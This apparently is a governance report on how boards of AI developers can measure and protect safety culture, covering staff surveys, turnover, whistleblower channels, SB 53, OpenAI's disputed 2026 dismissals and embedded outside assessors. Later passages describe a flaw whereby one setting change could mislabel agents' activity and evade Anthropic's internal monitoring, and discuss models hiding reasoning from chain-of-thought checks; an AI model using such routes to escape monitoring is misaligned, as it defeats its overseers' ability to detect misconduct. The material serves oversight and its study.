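An anonymous survey is the cheapest way to ask all staff for their views, but its results are easy to misread. Suppose 400 of a developer's 1,000 staff answer a survey, and 32 of them say they would be afraid to raise a safety concern. Management can accurately tell the board that 8% of respondents would be afraid, but that figure doesn't cover the 600 people who did not answer.

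But 600 people didn't answer. The true share could be anywhere from 3.2% (32 in 1,000), if none of them is afraid, to 63.2% (632 in 1,000), if all of them are. Neither extreme is likely. Contented people ignore surveys too, but frightened people have a particular reason to, so a director should suspect that the true share is above 8%.

The gap between the two limits equals the share of staff who did not reply. If 900 people had answered and 8% of them were afraid, the range would run only from 7.2% to 17.2%. Where the board can't get that many replies, it can have an outside firm pick 100 of the 600 who did not reply at random and persuade them to answer a few questions by phone. If 25 of those 100 were afraid, the best estimate for the whole company would be about 18%, more than double the figure in the board paper.

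Even if every employee answers a survey, the results are subject to the halo effect, in which a general mood colours every answer. Guiso's team found that companies' scores on its two integrity statements had a correlation of 0.91, and worried that well-paid staff might agree with everything. The team therefore adjusted for answers to statements that had little to do with integrity, such as whether the workplace was physically safe. An AI developer needs this precaution more than most companies do. For example, Anthropic's newly rich employees might say they were pleased with management on every subject if surveyed in the month after its listing.

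Answers to questions about events depend less on mood than answers to questions about feelings. Employees may agree with "I feel comfortable raising concerns" out of politeness, whereas "In the past six months, did you have a safety concern that you did not raise?" has a factual answer. A follow-up question can cover what happened to the concerns that people did raise. The wording should stay the same each year so that directors can see changes in the answers.

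Management can distort a survey without changing any answers. It can send the survey out a week after bonuses, drop a question that went badly last time, or report only the company average. If 8% of staff are afraid across the company, that average could hide a team of 20 in which half are. An outside firm should therefore hold the raw answers and report them by function and team directly to the board committee. It should merge groups smaller than about ten, because staff will not be frank if their manager can work out who said what.

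The same study gives boards a reason to start measuring before a listing. Publicly traded companies scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than similar private ones. This doesn't prove that listing lowers integrity. Only two firms had surveys from both before and after a listing, and the score fell sharply at one and rose slightly at the other. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, so it can still take a baseline. Anthropic can use any staff survey from before November 2026 as its baseline if it repeats the questions.

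### Departures and exit interviews

People who leave have acted on their opinion of the company, so a board can learn from departures without a survey. It should see them by team, because a problem with one vice-president will not show in the company-wide total.

A small team can have high turnover by chance, however. Suppose 4 of the 12 people on a safety testing team leave in a year, while the company as a whole loses 15% of its staff. Losing a third of the team may lead a director to conclude that something is wrong, since a team of 12 would lose about two people at the company's rate. If each person independently has a 15% chance of leaving, the chance that four or more leave is about 9%. A company with 30 teams of that size should therefore expect nearly three of them to lose at least four people in an ordinary year.

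The director should still call each of the four who left, since that takes little effort, but she shouldn't accuse anyone yet. If six had left, the probability would be about 0.5%, and if the same team lost four of 12 again the next year, the chance of two such years in a row would be under 1%. The calculation assumes that people decide separately, but friends often leave together to start a company, so clusters are more common than calculated.

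Which employees leave may matter more than how many. If the two people who ask for delays left, the turnover rate would barely change, but the next launch could go differently.

Exit interviews are meant to explain why people resign, but they often don't. Someone who needs a reference, or who still owns a lot of the company's shares, may say only that she is leaving for a new challenge. The interviewer usually works in human resources and reports to an executive. Management can also lower the number of resignations by recording some as dismissals for poor performance or by moving unhappy people to another team before they quit. The board's own analyst could contact former safety staff six months later, when they have less to lose, and ask what they would have changed. They will have forgotten some details by then, and these interviews will miss people who stayed and keep quiet.

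### Records of tests and decisions

Unlike surveys and interviews, records of work can show what people did. Internal audit, the company's own team of inspectors, usually reviews these records. It has access to everything and knows where to look, but it tends to check only whether people followed a procedure. At Commonwealth Bank, internal audit consistently reported high awareness of risk while serious problems went unresolved. Executives can also narrow an audit's scope, delay it until after a launch, or negotiate over the wording of the rating. The board committee should approve the audit plan and see the first draft of any report on safety.

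Decision records, such as launch approvals, minutes and messages between teams, let an analyst reconstruct how people made a choice. She might review the last ten launches and note when someone first raised each serious doubt, who heard about it and what changed as a result. If doubts regularly appear three weeks before launch and are missing from the final approval without explanation, the board has found a norm. The method misses what people settle in unrecorded conversations. Staff who know that a director may read their messages will also write more carefully, and managers can move awkward discussions to a phone call. An analyst who chooses the launches herself, without notice, will get a more representative sample than one who relies on a file from the launch team.

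The simplest of these indicators is the time a team spends on safety testing. Suppose a developer plans 20 days of testing, but the model arrives nine days late and the launch date doesn't move, so the testers get 11 days. Nobody has decided that safety matters less than the launch, and the final report may truthfully say that the team completed its tests. But if this happens on four launches out of five, people have learned that testing gets shortened when the schedule slips.

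Testing can also take fewer days because better tools have automated tests that people ran more slowly. The measure doesn't show whether the tests were good, and management can improve the numbers by planning only 11 days. The analyst should compare each plan with earlier ones and ask the testers, rather than the launch manager, whether they had enough time.

### Conversations without a manager present

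Directors learn different things from talking to staff than from reading metrics. Metrics may show that a team skipped its checks, but an engineer can explain that everyone thought the checks were useless and that she had already said so twice.

A director's conversations with staff work only if the director chooses whom to meet. A lunch that management organises tends to attract confident people with good news. A director could instead draw names at random from the staff list and see each person alone for half an hour. If one employee in ten knows about a particular problem, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 people chosen this way knows about it.

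Staff who know about a problem may not mention it to a director, who is a stranger with power over the company. Their managers can also coach them beforehand or ask them afterwards what the director wanted. The director should promise not to pass on names and should begin with ordinary questions about the work, such as what slowed down the last launch. She should also avoid being persuaded too easily by one vivid story. An angry engineer may be right, or may have lost an argument he deserved to lose, and the test records will help her tell which.

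### How the Dutch central bank examines boards

None of these sources is reliable enough alone, so the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), has built a method that doesn't depend on any single one. After the financial crisis, DNB concluded that it had learned too little from figures about the people who ran the banks. It hired specialists in behaviour, including psychologists, and began to examine how boards worked. DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a handbook for other regulators, describes the method.

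The examiners start with a single important decision, such as an acquisition or a new product. They read the minutes and ask each board member to complete a self-assessment. Some directors have sent a CV instead, or replied that they did not understand the questions. The examiners then interview directors and staff one at a time about what happened and who objected. They may also survey employees. Two of them sit in on a board meeting and note who speaks, for how long and whose remarks have any effect, paying little attention to the subject itself. The chief executive of the insurer Aegon doubted that this would work, but told a magazine that the meeting had become completely normal within minutes.

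In one examination, directors kept using the word "respect", so the examiners asked each of them what it meant. They found that the board members were still getting to know one another and were too polite to criticise anyone plainly. The examiners recorded this as a risk, which no survey would have included a question about.

DNB accepts a conclusion only if several of these instruments support it. Supervisors who took no part in the examination then challenge the findings, partly because the examiners have their own biases. The result is a rating of red, orange or green. Red calls for quick, formal action, orange for a frank discussion about change, and green for little more than encouragement.

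A safety committee could copy much of this. It might choose the last contested launch, or the decision in July 2026 to restart OpenAI's agent tests three days after a crash, and interview everyone involved separately. The central bank notes that people have to cooperate with an examiner who has power over them but don't have to be open, and that examiners often hear what is really going on only once staff begin to trust them. The committee would face the same difficulty.

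The evidence that the method works is encouraging but weak. By 2015 the central bank had carried out more than 50 assessments and found serious cultural problems in more than half of the boards it examined. Some directors lost their jobs as a result of the assessments. The central bank often chose institutions it was already worried about, so this is weak evidence about boards in general. A consultancy evaluated the programme and found that directors of nine institutions and outside experts mostly approved of it, but their approval does not establish that banks became safer.

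Later accounts also lack a comparison with similar banks that were not examined. DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) covers examinations at 19 banks since 2015, most of which began because of a specific concern. In a summary of that work, DNB (2023) said that much had improved but that directors should spend more time reflecting on how they work. Without a comparison, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the examinations. Wijnand Nuijts, whose team of 13 experts had by then completed about 100 assessments, conceded that the method was no panacea, according to FINSIA, an Australian professional body for finance.

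Steven Maijoor, the central bank's chair of supervision, says in Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision* that culture is ultimately about behaviour, which governance affects, and that supervisors shouldn't be too philosophical about it. This is good advice for boards too. Directors would do better to find out who spoke at the last launch meeting than to discuss at length whether their company is humble.

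### What an inquiry found at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank of Australia was the country's largest financial institution, with a long record of financial success and some of the industry's best customer satisfaction scores. It had also sold unsuitable insurance, charged for financial advice that customers never received and broken rules against money laundering. In August 2017 the banking regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), announced an inquiry into the causes, and later named a three-person panel to run it.

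Laker, Broadbent and Samuel (2018), in *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia*, combined several kinds of evidence. Over about six months, the panel and its staff:

- interviewed more than 90 current and former directors, executives and managers;
- sent 61 questions to nearly 10,000 people and received about 6,000 replies;
- held 11 confidential focus groups with about 110 managers, whom they had chosen at random;
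- read more than 10,000 documents, including board papers and emails;
- studied several recent incidents to see how people had made decisions.

Some of the survey's results would have reassured the board. Over 90% of respondents agreed that the bank had clearly communicated their responsibilities for managing risk. Staff said in both the survey and focus groups that they felt safe to speak up. The bank's SpeakUP campaign, which had run since 2014, seems to have worked.

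But relatively few respondents thought that their colleagues were good at dealing with issues before they became major problems. The documents showed that managers repeatedly extended deadlines for fixing problems, or marked problems as resolved and later had to reopen them, which may explain this result. Staff had learned to raise issues without expecting anyone to solve them. A board that measured only whether people dared to speak up would have missed this, so an AI developer should also track how long each concern stays open.

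Staff views of their leaders were similarly split. Staff generally agreed that leaders sent consistent messages about risk, but far fewer believed that senior leaders meant what they said or set an example. A question about messages measures the communications department's work, whereas questions about leaders' sincerity and example are closer to the one that Guiso's team found useful.

Two of the panel's other findings should particularly worry mission-bound companies. Financial success had "dulled the senses" of the bank, because people who were succeeding saw little reason to doubt themselves. Colleagues also trusted one another and valued consensus, and they too readily excused poor results because everyone had meant well. Staff who joined an AI developer to make the technology safe may be even more inclined to assume that a colleague who skipped a test was acting in humanity's interests.

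The inquiry has limits as a model. The panel surveyed only the top five layers of the bank, so it heard little from junior staff. It also knew about the scandals before it began, so it could easily have seen flaws in ordinary habits. After the report, the regulator asked 36 other financial institutions to assess themselves and concluded that the weaknesses were not unique to Commonwealth Bank, according to InvestorDaily's *Financial sector rife with complacency and poor culture* (2019). That makes the findings more useful to other boards, but less convincing as an explanation of why this bank got into so much trouble.

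Fixing the problems took much longer than diagnosing them. The bank gave the regulator a legally enforceable undertaking in May 2018 (APRA, 2018), and consultants were still reviewing the reforms nearly eight years later (Promontory, *RAP Sustainability Review*, 2026).

### Safety climate and accidents

Industries where people get hurt may be a closer comparison for an AI developer than banks, which mostly lose money when their culture fails. Researchers have long studied "safety climate" in those industries, meaning what staff believe about the priority their company really gives to safety.

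*Safety Climate and Injuries*, a 2010 meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and colleagues, found that a worse safety climate went with more injuries. Of the parts of climate, staff's view of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries best. But past injuries predicted climate better than climate predicted later injuries. People who have just seen a colleague hurt tend to think less of their employer's safety. A survey at OpenAI soon after the attack on Hugging Face would therefore partly measure staff's reaction to the attack, and a poor score would be weak evidence of what they had believed before it.

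Factories also have enough injuries to count. Nobody can run the same study on catastrophes from advanced AI, and a board that waited for the data would act too late. Near misses are the best available substitute, if staff report them. A rise in reports may mean that staff have become more careless or more honest, so the board should look at how serious the reported events are as well as how many there were.

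The Australian panel drew a related lesson from oil and gas, nuclear power and aviation. Companies in those industries began with rules and targets, but incidents continued. They then tried to create what Laker and colleagues call "chronic unease", a habit of looking for trouble when nothing seems wrong. The change typically took more than ten years. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and both have grown so fast that many of their staff joined only recently.

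### Evidence from AI developers

Outsiders learn about conduct inside AI developers largely from particular events. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has formally requested two delays, which shows that it has used its power. To judge whether it does so often enough, a director would need to know how many releases it considered, how many staff had wanted a delay and what was found in the extra time. The history of the Hugging Face attack is more informative, because it records the earlier warnings and the decision to resume testing. But it describes one chain of events that ended badly, so it doesn't show how often staff at OpenAI stop a test when they should.

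The large studies of corporate values don't fill this gap. Guiso's surveys ended in 2011, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and the Glassdoor comparison used data from 2019, when OpenAI was a small laboratory and Anthropic had not been founded. AI researchers with a strong sense of mission and shares worth millions may answer surveys differently from the staff of an ordinary large company. None of these studies tests whether dangerous mistakes are less likely when a board measures conduct.

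AI developers have an advantage because so much of their work leaves a digital trace. Since Claude models now write most of Anthropic's code, the company's board has good reason to ask how carefully people check it. The board could have a small team slip 50 harmless faults into code awaiting review and count how many the reviewers catch. If they caught 45 in the spring and 31 in the autumn, directors would know that reviewers were reading less carefully, whatever staff had said in a survey.

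## Protect and hear employees who raise concerns

Planted faults can show a board that code reviewers have become careless, but the reviewers probably knew months earlier and could have explained why. Directors depend on employees for bad news like this because managers often have reasons to soften it or pass it on late.

The best evidence on employees who raise concerns comes from corporate fraud cases. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 17% of them to light, a larger share than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name became known, the employee reported losing their job, quitting under pressure or having their duties changed. Fraud is at least clearly illegal, whereas an engineer worried about a safety test may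 not be able to point to any broken law.

Employees can also speak up without the board hearing about it. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a letter from members of Congress described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. A board needs a way to hear such a warning even after an executive has responded to it.

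### A reporting channel, step by step

Take the engineer whose colleagues marked 40 failed checks as "not applicable", and whose manager promised to tidy up the records after the launch.

An employee with a safety concern needs a way to report it that bypasses her manager and his superiors. Many companies pay an outside firm to run a hotline and a web form, with a mailbox where investigators can send questions to employees who stay anonymous. The firm should send each safety report to the compliance department and the board's safety committee at the same time, so that no single executive can withhold it. At an AI developer, the evidence often consists of confidential test logs or model designs, so the company should state in writing that staff may send such material through the channel. Otherwise an employee could break the confidentiality rules by reporting a danger.

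An anonymous report can still give away who made it. If only six people know about the 40 entries, her manager can guess who reported them, and the form should warn her of that risk.

Somebody must decide quickly how urgent each report is. A complaint about an unfair bonus can wait a week, but a report that monitoring has failed during a live test should reach the committee's chair the same day. The person who sorts reports should not be able to close a safety report alone, and a report that accuses an executive should never go to that executive.

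A board committee could read every internal report that concerned safety. NAVEX, a company that runs hotlines, puts the median at roughly 1.5 reports a year for every 100 employees, so a developer with 5,000 staff might expect about 75. Most would concern pay, harassment or quarrels. Directors shouldn't treat a rising count as bad news. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that staff report more where they expect someone to act.

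**Investigation.** The investigator should copy the test records before she interviews anyone, because the manager has already said he plans to change them. She might find that 30 of the 40 checks did not apply and that the team should have run the other ten. She should state in writing who knew and which rule they broke, and she should be fair to the manager, since people who report concerns are sometimes wrong.

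Managers rarely admit to retaliation, so banning it achieves little unless someone also checks ordinary personnel decisions. For a year after an employee reports a concern, the company could require a lawyer who works for the board committee to approve any dismissal, demotion or bonus cut that affects that employee. Managers would have to write down their reasons before they acted. The company should still be able to discipline the employee for misconduct, since someone who raises a real danger may also leak a trade secret. The rule can't protect people who stay anonymous, because the lawyer wouldn't know which decisions to review.

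The engineer should hear what the investigator found and what changed, even if the answer disappoints her. If she heard nothing, she would conclude, as Commonwealth Bank's staff did, that raising an issue does not get it solved. If she thinks the answer is wrong, she should be able to ask the committee to look again.

The board committee should see the original text of serious concerns, because summaries tend to make them sound milder. It should also see figures on how long concerns stay open and how the people who raised them have fared.

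### What California law requires

California's SB 53 has required parts of such a channel since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI and Anthropic are both large frontier developers.

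A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for disclosing certain dangers, or use a policy or contract to prevent the disclosure. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

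A large developer must also:

- give covered employees a reasonable way to report these dangers anonymously inside the company;
- update the person who reported every month on the investigation and any action taken;
- share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses.

An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. This demanding standard gives companies a good reason to document dismissals properly.

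The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who tests models qualifies, but a recruiter or salesperson who overhears something alarming probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report illegal conduct, but it may not cover those who report a dangerous decision that is legal.

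Protection under SB 53 also depends on whom the employee tells. The law covers disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or outside safety organisations. A director of the company probably counts as having authority over everyone who works there. It is less certain that Kolter and Christiano do, because they are directors of the OpenAI Foundation and not of OpenAI Group, which employs the researchers. OpenAI could remove the doubt by stating in its own policy that any employee may report to the SSC.

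Kolter should also receive the quarterly reports and other regular papers that go to the Group's directors. But quarterly reports can be too slow. In the summer of 2026, about two weeks passed between the first suspicious activity and the attack on Hugging Face. A board that wanted a useful channel would treat SB 53 as a minimum, open the channel to all staff and contractors, and have urgent reports delivered at once.

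### OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI's current rules for staff who raise concerns grew out of a dispute over former employees. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing employees had to promise in writing never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

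Altman apologised and said he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that contained the relevant powers and had his signature on them. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Creates Oversight Board Featuring Sam Altman After Dissolving Safety Team* (2024) reported that OpenAI dropped the policy within days. The company also released former staff from their promises and said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares. That may be true, but people who expect to lose most of their wealth if they speak out will usually keep quiet, so the company would never have needed to carry out the threat. A director who asked how often OpenAI had used the clause would have been told it never had, and could have been wrongly reassured.

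In June 2024 current and former employees asked AI developers in an open letter to let staff raise concerns internally and in public without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). They wanted an anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to a qualified independent organisation. In July whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure terms were illegally restrictive. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley then took up the complaint. Other senators noticed that OpenAI required its suppliers to have whistleblower channels and strict rules against retaliation, and they asked in a letter from Senator Schatz's office whether OpenAI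 followed these practices itself.

### What the two companies have promised since

OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. It lets staff report concerns to a manager, to human resources or legal, or through an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. It prohibits retaliation for concerns raised in good faith and confirms that staff may take them to government agencies.

Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. That October, Anthropic made a broader promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, that no such clause would prevent people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. Staff could also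 report breaches of the policy anonymously to the executive in charge of it, with a route to the board if the report concerned that executive. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so its directors should check that each new version keeps these terms.

Both companies' promises mainly cover reports to management or government and criticism by former employees. They give much less guidance to a safety researcher who talks to outsiders every day as part of the job, about work that is partly secret. Anthropic addressed this when it gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access much like an employee's. It told its own employees to share information with METR's staff except in listed categories, such as model architectures. OpenAI's rules for such conversations are central to a dispute over three dismissals.

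### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang helped run the programme that produces safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

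Korbak and Balesni had also campaigned to keep models "monitorable". Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can check this chain of thought for signs of misconduct. Newer designs could do more of the reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal, which Balesni says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. The Wall Street Journal reported these details in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

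On 1 September the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security team called in several employees, including these three, whom it asked to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

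OpenAI first said publicly that the fired safety team members had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct.

The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to the SSC, the internal Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to The Information and said they had never exceeded their job mandates in dealing with outsiders. They wrote that OpenAI had been developing its policies for the Hugging Face inquiry "in real time" and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. They worried that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to embed outside safety auditors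 as it had promised, keep its models monitorable, and set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express reproduced in full. They said the three had broken clear policies and that the company had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that OpenAI had ever fired anyone for raising concerns and said they agreed with the letter on monitorability. In KJZZ's report for NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI added that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

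| Disputed point | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account | Records that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak to The Information | None of them was the source | It questioned them during a leak inquiry; its public statements do not name them as the source | Access logs for the documents behind the article |
| Korbak's contact with METR | It was his job, and he heard only verbally that it was the reason for his dismissal | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason | Dated policies; his internal messages; METR's own records |
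| Balesni's contact with Greenblatt | He had permission to talk to him and removed company secrets from the proposal | He broke clear policies on sensitive information | The written permission; the version he sent |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | She had asked the IT department to remove it, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself | IT requests; mailbox logs; the executive's recollection |
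| A shared "board-level memo" | They heard rumours, but nobody raised it with them | No public details | The memo's distribution list; the security team's file |

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not described any specific violation, which makes its account hard to test. But companies often keep personnel matters private, and the details might reveal the model designs OpenAI was trying to protect. The researchers have been much more specific, but they have an obvious interest in their own version, and the disappearing messages that might have cleared them are gone. Korbak says such messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is plausible, but they are a poor choice for official business during an inquiry because somebody may later need to know who said what.

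Not all of the researchers claim to know OpenAI's motive. Korbak believes he was fired because he had spent months warning about monitorability, according to The Indian Express (2026). The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported that Balesni called the dismissals pretextual, but later said part of him wished the cause was only a badly run investigation, mixed with "paranoia and lack of sleep".

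It is also unclear whether SB 53 would protect them. They probably count as covered employees, and warning their managers about unmonitorable models might be a protected disclosure. But a court could treat an argument about future designs as a research disagreement instead of a report of a specific danger. METR and Greenblatt are not on the law's list of recipients, so OpenAI might lawfully dismiss someone just for talking to them.

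OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, though he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In an interview that year, Aschenbrenner also said OpenAI had reprimanded him for sending directors a memo about weak security. The company denied dismissing him for raising concerns with the board. The case gave directors good reason to ask for a precise written rule on what staff may share with outside researchers.

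On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to promise that OpenAI would not dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin reports that they asked him 11 sets of questions, including what the three researchers had shared and why that justified dismissal, and wanted answers by 13 November. One of the researchers' fears has not fully come true, because OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors in November. But Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three researchers consider the access far short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI's public replies have come from management, and no finding by the SSC is publicly known.

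### How a board could examine a disputed dismissal

A board should examine any dismissal of an employee who had recently raised a serious safety concern or helped to investigate a safety incident. All three researchers had raised such concerns, and two had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry. A board cannot reopen every dismissal, and managers would be right to object if it tried.

**Independent counsel.** The SSC should hire a law firm that had no part in the dismissals and does little other work for OpenAI. The firm should report to the committee, not the company's general counsel. Any director who discussed the monitorability proposal with Balesni is a potential witness and should step aside. The committee should avoid relying on safety executives for technical advice on this case, because Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him.

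Counsel would need the security team's whole file as well as the summary that executives saw. Dated copies of each policy may be among the most useful documents. If the rule against Signal appeared on 20 August, for example, messages sent in July would have to be judged very differently from messages sent in September. Counsel should also read what executives wrote to one another before the decision, and speak to Greenblatt and METR, who may have kept copies of documents that OpenAI's staff no longer have. All three researchers should see the specific allegations, including any about the board-level memo, and have a chance to respond.

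**A written standard.** Before reading the evidence, the committee should write down what would justify a dismissal, so that nobody can adjust the test to suit the result. It could ask three questions about each person separately:

1. Did this person break a rule that was in writing at the time and that staff could reasonably understand?
2. Would OpenAI have dismissed someone who did the same thing but had never raised a safety concern?
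3. Did the people who made the decision discuss those concerns or hold them against this person?

The committee may learn most by checking how the company treated other employees who did the same thing. Suppose 12 people at OpenAI used Signal with outside assessors that summer, and the company dismissed two and spoke to none of the others. Management would have to explain the difference, though it would not prove retaliation, since the two might have shared something much more sensitive. The company's account would look much stronger if it had also dismissed a product manager who did the same thing but never talked about safety. The committee could adopt SB 53's burden of proof and uphold a dismissal only if the evidence clearly showed that it would have happened even if the employee had not raised concerns.

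In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concludes that AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The SSC could reduce that control by publishing the law firm's name, the number of people it interviewed, the questions it asked and its conclusion on each. It can say whether somebody leaked a model's design without describing the design. Personal details are harder to publish, but the researchers have already made much of their case public, and the committee could ask for their consent to publish the rest. If the firm found against the researchers, publishing its findings would help OpenAI more than another statement from management. If it found in their favour, the committee should be ready to recommend compensating them or offering them their jobs back.

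The SSC could do some of this work without waiting for an inquiry. The researchers asked for clear rules on dealing with outside safety organisations, which makes sense whichever account is true. The committee could require, within a month, a two-page policy listing what staff may share, whom they must ask about the rest and which messaging apps they may use. It could also check whether staff are afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI says that critical debates happen every day, while Korbak, quoted in Hindustan Times, reports hearing from former colleagues that they fear speaking up. A short anonymous survey of the safety teams, run by an outside firm that reports directly to the committee, would provide better evidence than either statement.

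### Concerns that went outside the formal channels

Staff at AI developers often bypass the official channel, particularly when many of them share a concern about company policy. KJZZ reports that in July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them worked at OpenAI. Directors could learn of these concerns from the letter itself, without a hotline.

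Open argument can work faster than a formal complaint. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor report based on internal Slack messages, describes a dispute between staff and Greg Brockman. The account starts on 1 June, when Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed employees a preview of a blog post about the company's views on AI policy. Politics continued to divide the company that summer. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven employees gave more than $215,000 to a group that supports stricter safety rules and was partly meant to counter a political network that Brockman backs.

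OpenAI's leaders have had reason to take staff anger seriously since employees threatened to leave in November 2023. But this kind of pressure depends on many employees joining in. Hundreds of people may argue with an executive about politics, but an engineer who notices a faulty monitoring check may be the only one who understands it. Directors should therefore ask for a short account of the largest internal disputes each quarter, but they should not treat arguments on Slack as evidence that the channel for individual concerns works.

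Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, days after calling METR's report on the Hugging Face attack a shock. He warned that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. Politicians took notice, and within weeks Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had endorsed the idea of pacing development, a response that a hotline report seems unlikely to have produced.

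A channel for reporting broken rules would also have been a poor fit for Coxon's warning. He objected to the direction of a whole industry, and an investigator could have found that Anthropic had followed all its policies. But directors who must weigh the company's mission need to know when a researcher has lost confidence in how the company is pursuing it, preferably before he says so publicly. Anthropic's safety and risk committee could invite anyone on the research staff to put such an objection in writing and discuss it with a director, and could offer the same meeting to those who have already decided to resign.

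## Bring in outside assessors

A director who hears a researcher's concerns will usually hear a different account from management. An outsider with no career at the company to protect can check both accounts against the company's records. Anthropic and OpenAI have each agreed to host embedded assessors, outside researchers who work inside a developer with agreed access to check its safety claims. These assessors mostly examine AI models and the systems that contain them, but a board could use a similar arrangement to examine how people at the company behave.

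### What an outsider adds

Management reports leave out what managers have stopped noticing. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found a flaw that Anthropic's staff had missed despite knowing the company's systems. Changing a single setting could mislabel the agents' activity and make Anthropic much less likely to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's systems, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

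Charnock and colleagues expect staff to mention things to on-site assessors in passing that they would not report through a formal channel, including concerns they haven't raised with management. They list this as a risk to the developer's secrets, but for a director who wants to understand the culture, it is probably the best reason to have an assessor on site.

But a short visit has limits. When METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack, their planned two days at OpenAI's offices grew to six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to review, and could not query the model involved or look directly at infrastructure data. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother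 Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

### Terms that decide what a review is worth

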